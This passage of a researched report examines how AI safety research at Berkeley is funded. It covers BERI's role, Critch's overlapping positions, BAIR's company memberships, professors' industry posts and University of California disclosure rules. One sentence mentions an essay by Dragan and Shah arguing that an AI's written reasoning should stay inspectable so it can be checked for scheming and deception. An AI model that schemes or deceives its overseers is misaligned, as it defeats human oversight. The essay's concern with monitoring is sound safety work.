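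The comments give a better idea of what researchers valued. Several researchers praised quick replies and help with processes that were otherwise painful or impossible. One complained that BERI's advice was sometimes wrong, and another had lost BERI's support after leaving an organization. These comments make it easy to believe that BERI saves researchers time. The 35% figure is much less reliable, and it can't be applied to CHAI because the survey covered every university.

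### Growth beyond Berkeley

BERI was working with 37 university groups by early 2024. BERI (2024) reported that it took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year, and that its full-time core staff grew from one person to two. Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024. Academics whose research fits BERI's mission can apply, and those it selects start on a trial basis. BERI buys them equipment, software and food, gives them an Uber account for travel, and hires experts to support their research.

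BERI has also become a fiscal sponsor for projects that aren't charities themselves, which means it receives donations for them and takes legal responsibility for how they use the money. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI sponsored MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, until MATS became a separate charity. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $345,000 for MATS and named BERI as the charity that would receive it.

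In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. It was also looking for a deputy director who would eventually run the organization. In 2022 it had $6.9 million in revenue and $3.4 million in expenses, according to Intellispect's data from tax filings.

Little of this growth involves Berkeley. In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3 million for BERI and the projects it hosts, not counting pledges that depend on other donations. Almost $1.4 million of that was for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Only $57,000 was specifically for a Berkeley group, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and the fund has listed no grant for BERI's work with CHAI since 2023.

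### Critch's several roles

Critch has been involved at nearly every stage of the funding from Tallinn to CHAI. He co-founded BERI and is now its volunteer president. He worked full-time as a research scientist at CHAI and still has a part-time appointment there. He also helped direct Tallinn's giving, first through BERI and then through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he established with Tallinn's support.

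In 2021, a fund that Critch had established recommended $898,000 for his own work at CHAI, more than the $779,000 it had recommended for the whole center in the previous round. The fund's assessors are independent, and the money went to the UC Berkeley Foundation rather than to Critch personally. But the fund's grant list doesn't show whether he took part in the round that funded his work. There is no public evidence that he misused his position, though outsiders have little way to check.

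BERI had already begun to separate itself from Tallinn's giving. In August 2019 it announced that other teams would take over his grants to organizations (Griffes, 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*). BERI then provided about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund. BERI's own grantmaking is now small, with two grants in 2023 totaling about $66,000 (Grantable, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). Sawyer Bernath took over running BERI in 2020, which further reduced Critch's control. However, Critch oversaw the handover and was expected to keep advising Tallinn, so the change separated the two organizations more than it separated his roles.

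The other concern is that BERI spends money outside the university's procedures. This lets it act quickly, but the university's hiring and purchasing rules help prevent waste and favoritism. Donors and the public have to rely on BERI's own safeguards for the money it spends.

BERI's *Transparency* page includes bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy, annual reports for 2020 to 2023, and audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. Accountants reviewed but did not audit the 2019 accounts, and the page lists no accounts for 2018. Those two years are important because BERI was still giving away Tallinn's money. According to Charity Navigator's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI's tax filing for fiscal 2024 reported an audit oversight committee, no significant diversion of assets and no loans to officers. These are useful financial checks, but they don't show how BERI chooses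 between requests from different labs.

BERI's donors are also hard to identify. BERI names only those who agree to be named. Tax filings show $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, according to Grantable, and about two-thirds came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation hosts donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one there, but the filings list the foundation, not the account holder who recommended each grant.

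## Company membership of BAIR and researchers' ties to industry

Companies support AI research at Berkeley through the Open Research Commons, BAIR's membership program. They have described what members receive, but neither the fee nor how much of the money goes to safety research is public. Some professors who study AI safety also have more direct ties to industry, through jobs at companies or outside labs they run.

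### The members since 2019

The founding members were Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip designer Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019), the company's research division, said that professors with posts at both Facebook and Berkeley had greatly helped create the partnership. One was Jitendra Malik, a founding director of BAIR and a research director at Facebook AI, who also announced Facebook's part in the agreement.

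Microsoft joined later. Microsoft Research supports doctoral students who work on its joint projects with BAIR, and gives students and faculty access to computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In November 2024, the computer vision company Clarifai (2024) announced that it had also joined. It wanted to work with BAIR on large models and bring open-source research into products for business customers.

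Companies tend to publicize joining a program like this and not leaving it, so these announcements can't establish who is still a member.

### How a joint project starts

Each Facebook project needed a BAIR student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher, an arrangement Malik called a triangle. Facebook planned to start up to eight projects a year for five years. They would cover topics including robotics, computer vision, computational linguistics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

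A Facebook scientific committee managed the partnership and was responsible for identifying projects that could both advance the students' research and have an effect in the real world. Facebook therefore had a say in the topics, although it couldn't start a project that no student or professor wanted to do. Wave Computing said the students led the design of the projects, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*. Both accounts may be right, since students can design their own projects and still lean towards ideas that a company committee is likely to pick.

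Company researchers could also work on campus. In 2019 BAIR was about to move into a 27,000-square-foot space with room for more than a dozen faculty and 120 students. Wave Computing said the space would also have an equal number of places for visiting company researchers and people from other BAIR labs. Students would share the building with researchers from companies that might later hire them. Georgia Gkioxari, one of the Facebook scientists who welcomed the partnership, had done her doctoral research at BAIR.

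### Who owns the results

Facebook said it expected the researchers to publish all their work and release the code as open source. Wave Computing said Berkeley and all its commercial partners would share the results and the intellectual property. These statements are compatible if members get only the same open-source license as everyone else.

If members get rights that outsiders don't, the university has to treat the money as a sponsored award, with overhead, rather than as a gift.

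Expecting publication is also weaker than requiring it. The announcements don't explain what happens if a company wants to file a patent first or objects to a result.

### What a membership might cost

BAIR's fee is not public, but the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* lists three prices:

| Annual fee | Main benefits |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | Events, a logo display and a discount on some courses |
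| $150,000 | Also recruiting access to students, meetings with faculty and involvement in one research theme |
| $300,000 | Also a second research theme, contact with several research groups and named support for research or a scholar |

Companies at the two higher levels can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000. Stanford's center releases all its research and software as open source, so members pay for contact with researchers and students rather than for exclusive results.

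These prices give only a sense of scale, since BAIR is a general AI lab and may offer quite different terms. Eight companies paying Stanford's top fee would contribute $2.4 million a year, about the same as Open Philanthropy's average annual support for CHAI under the 2021 renewal.

### How much reaches safety research

There is no public breakdown of the Commons' spending by subject. The fields that Facebook and Microsoft named don't include safety or alignment. Microsoft's page quotes Dragan on a shared passion for "responsible, human-focused AI", and Clarifai said members would study ethical considerations, among other things, but neither company named a safety project.

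Some safety research could still fit the companies' lists. For example, Dragan's work on robots that move around people belongs to robotics. A reinforcement learning project might study what happens when designers give a system the wrong goal, or it might study how to train the system faster, so the name of the field isn't enough to identify safety research.

A company's membership in BAIR doesn't show that it paid for a particular safety paper by a BAIR professor. The paper's acknowledgments are better evidence, because authors usually thank their funders there. A co-author from a company is weaker evidence, since company staff can work with academics without their employer paying the university.

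Among the leading AI developers, Google was a founding member, but the announcements don't mention OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's money for The Alignment Project supports Berkeley only if researchers there win grants from that fund. There is no public total for smaller kinds of help from these companies, such as fellowships or free use of their models.

### Dragan's post at Google DeepMind

Dragan is on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her biography on Underline. A profile by the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists both posts. By September 2026, the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on advanced AI for the company, had published an essay by Dragan and Rohin Shah. They argued that developers should keep an AI's written reasoning open to inspection so that people can check it for scheming and deception.

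Before taking this job, Dragan was already studying what a system should be trying to achieve. In *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference in July 2025, Dragan traced this question from robot arms in graduate school to self-driving cars and virtual assistants at Berkeley, then to the car company Waymo and Google's Gemini model. Dragan thought it a deeper and harder problem than how to achieve the goal.

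A job like this can influence a lab even if the company gives the lab no money. InterACT's students may want to study Google's models, criticize its safety practices or apply to work there. Some might avoid an awkward topic without anyone asking them to. But their professor also knows which safety problems come up in building a leading model, and few academics can learn this from outside the company.

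Dragan has kept publishing with Berkeley colleagues. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists two 2025 papers by Dragan and Steinhardt, including *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, written with Erik Jones. That title is an uncomfortable conclusion for any developer that checks only whether its own model is safe, which could include Google. The paper shows that Dragan could publish a finding that is inconvenient for AI companies, though one paper can't settle whether the job has affected the lab's choice of topics.

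### Steinhardt's role at Transluce

Steinhardt is an associate professor at Berkeley and the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. He was once a postdoc at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. In MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he states that he is also a member of BAIR.

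Transluce has no shareholders, so Steinhardt doesn't have the same reason as a company executive to protect a product. But Transluce needs donors and access to the models it studies, and AI companies control access to many of those models. Steinhardt also has to split his time between Transluce and Berkeley and decide where a new idea or a promising researcher belongs.

Researchers' outside ties also make the funding harder to trace. A paper with Steinhardt's name on it could come from his Berkeley students, Transluce's staff or both, so a reader can't assume that Open Philanthropy's computing grant to the university paid for everything he publishes.

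### The university's rules on outside work

The University of California has separate rules for professors' time and their financial interests. UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)* explains how the Los Angeles campus applies the university-wide policy on professors' time. Professors, including those on leave, need approval before they take an outside job, help found a company or accept an executive position. Going on leave therefore wouldn't exempt Dragan, and the rule also covers Steinhardt's position as a chief executive.

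Professors need only report consulting and seats on outside boards once a year. They must get their department chair's approval before involving a student in outside work, which offers some protection to students whose supervisor has a company.

The University of California also limits outside professional work to 39 days a year for professors with full-time academic-year appointments and 48 for those with year-round appointments, according to its *Annual Report on Compensated Outside Professional Activities*. Running a company's safety research takes more than 39 days a year, which helps explain why a professor would take leave to do it. Since July 2024 the university has also counted in-kind research support as outside compensation. Its *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions* gives laboratory space, equipment and staff paid by an outsider as examples.

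### What professors have to disclose

The rules on financial interests apply when a private funder supports a professor's research. Before the university accepts the money, the professor must file a state form, the 700-U, disclosing any interest in that funder. The form also covers the interests of a spouse or registered partner and dependent children. The University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* (2018) sets these thresholds:

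| Interest in the funder | Professor must disclose | Independent committee must review |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Any business position, including consultant | Director, officer, partner, trustee, employee or manager |
| Investment | $2,000 or more | $10,000 or more |
| Income or loans | $500 or more | $10,000 or more in a year, counted together with gifts and travel |
| Gifts | $50 or more | Counted in the same $10,000 |
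| Travel | $50 or more as a gift, $500 or more as income | Counted in the same $10,000 |

A campus official can review smaller interests. The university must finish the review and deal with any conflict before it spends the money. Campus committees try to ensure that outside interests don't compromise a professor's research, reporting of results or mentoring of students, according to the University of California's *Research Conflict of Interest Coordinators*.

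If Google gave InterACT a grant for a project led by Dragan, the committee would therefore have to review it. But if a foundation paid for Dragan to lead a Berkeley study of Gemini, the job at Google wouldn't appear on this form, because Dragan would have no interest in the foundation. Google would still have more at stake in the results than the foundation.

The policy has other gaps. Only the people in charge of a project have to file, so a student with a company internship usually doesn't have to. It covers gifts for a particular project, professor or professor's lab, but it might not cover a company's gift to BAIR as a whole.

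The completed forms are public records. ProPublica's *Dollars for Profs* (2019) collected 397 disclosures from Berkeley. Sergey Levine filed one about Google in 2018, while Open Philanthropy was funding the four-year safety project. Trevor Darrell, a co-founder of BAIR, disclosed an interest in Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, in 2017. Andrew Critch disclosed an interest in BERI in 2018, so he had told the university about at least one of his overlapping roles.

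ProPublica doesn't give amounts for these three disclosures or identify the research they concerned. A disclosure isn't evidence of misconduct. The database stopped in December 2019, before most of the funding and jobs described here. Anyone who wants newer forms has to get them from the university.

### Common ties, and less evidence of changed findings

Industry ties are common in the fields closest to AI safety. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. Since 2.68% had no academic authors, about nine in ten of the industry papers were collaborations with academics. The number of these collaborations has been growing faster, especially since 2016 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

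Company money also funds widely cited papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers became more common and more influential over that period. They drew more heavily on other industry-funded work than other papers did, and they tended to cite recent research.

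Industry-funded papers may be cited more because companies fund researchers who were already successful, or because they provide computing that makes better experiments possible. But if these papers get the most citations and mostly cite each other, students looking for important problems will still tend to find the ones that companies care about. The data end in 2022, before the recent surge in AI spending, so they may understate how common company funding is now.

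CHAI's work on recommender systems has taken it into social media research, where *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 14% of authors had ties to Meta. Authors with three or more papers in the leading journals were likely to have an industry tie that they should disclose, and those with six or more almost always had one. Funding and collaboration were more common than past or present employment, so a disclosure rule that covered only jobs would miss most of the ties.

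Researchers don't always disclose their ties to industry. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) found that 13 of the 19 papers at PrivacyCon, a US government privacy conference, had authors with financial ties to Google. Only two papers mentioned such a tie. The article covered a single conference a decade ago, and some of the ties were in the past, but Google had an obvious interest in the topic.

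These studies measure ties, citations and disclosure, but none shows that a company's money changed a result. A better test would compare the conclusions of funded and independent researchers who studied the same question, such as whether a particular safety method works. Even that test could miss a company's influence over which questions researchers study.

### The case for working with companies

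If the Commons' researchers publish their results and code openly, a member can't easily suppress an unwelcome finding, and its competitors can check the work. But publication doesn't help with projects that a company committee turned down or that students never proposed.

Having several members protects BAIR as a whole, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other and BAIR could probably survive losing any one of them. A student whose project has a single company partner has less protection. The members also share some interests, so perhaps none of them would welcome an argument for stricter regulation of all large AI developers, even if they might welcome a study that embarrassed a rival.

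The strongest argument for company partnerships is that they give researchers access to computing power, data and skilled collaborators. Malik expected BAIR's researchers to get all three from Facebook. He pointed out that many ideas behind the AI boom went back to the 1980s, and that computing power and data had made the recent progress possible. Safety researchers particularly need this kind of help because they can't learn how a company's most advanced model behaves by studying a small one on a university computer.

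The same access gives a company influence, because it can decide which models outsiders may examine and what they may do with them. Philanthropic money for computing, like Steinhardt's grant, lets a lab run experiments on models that anyone can download, but it can't buy access to the internals of a model that the developer keeps private.
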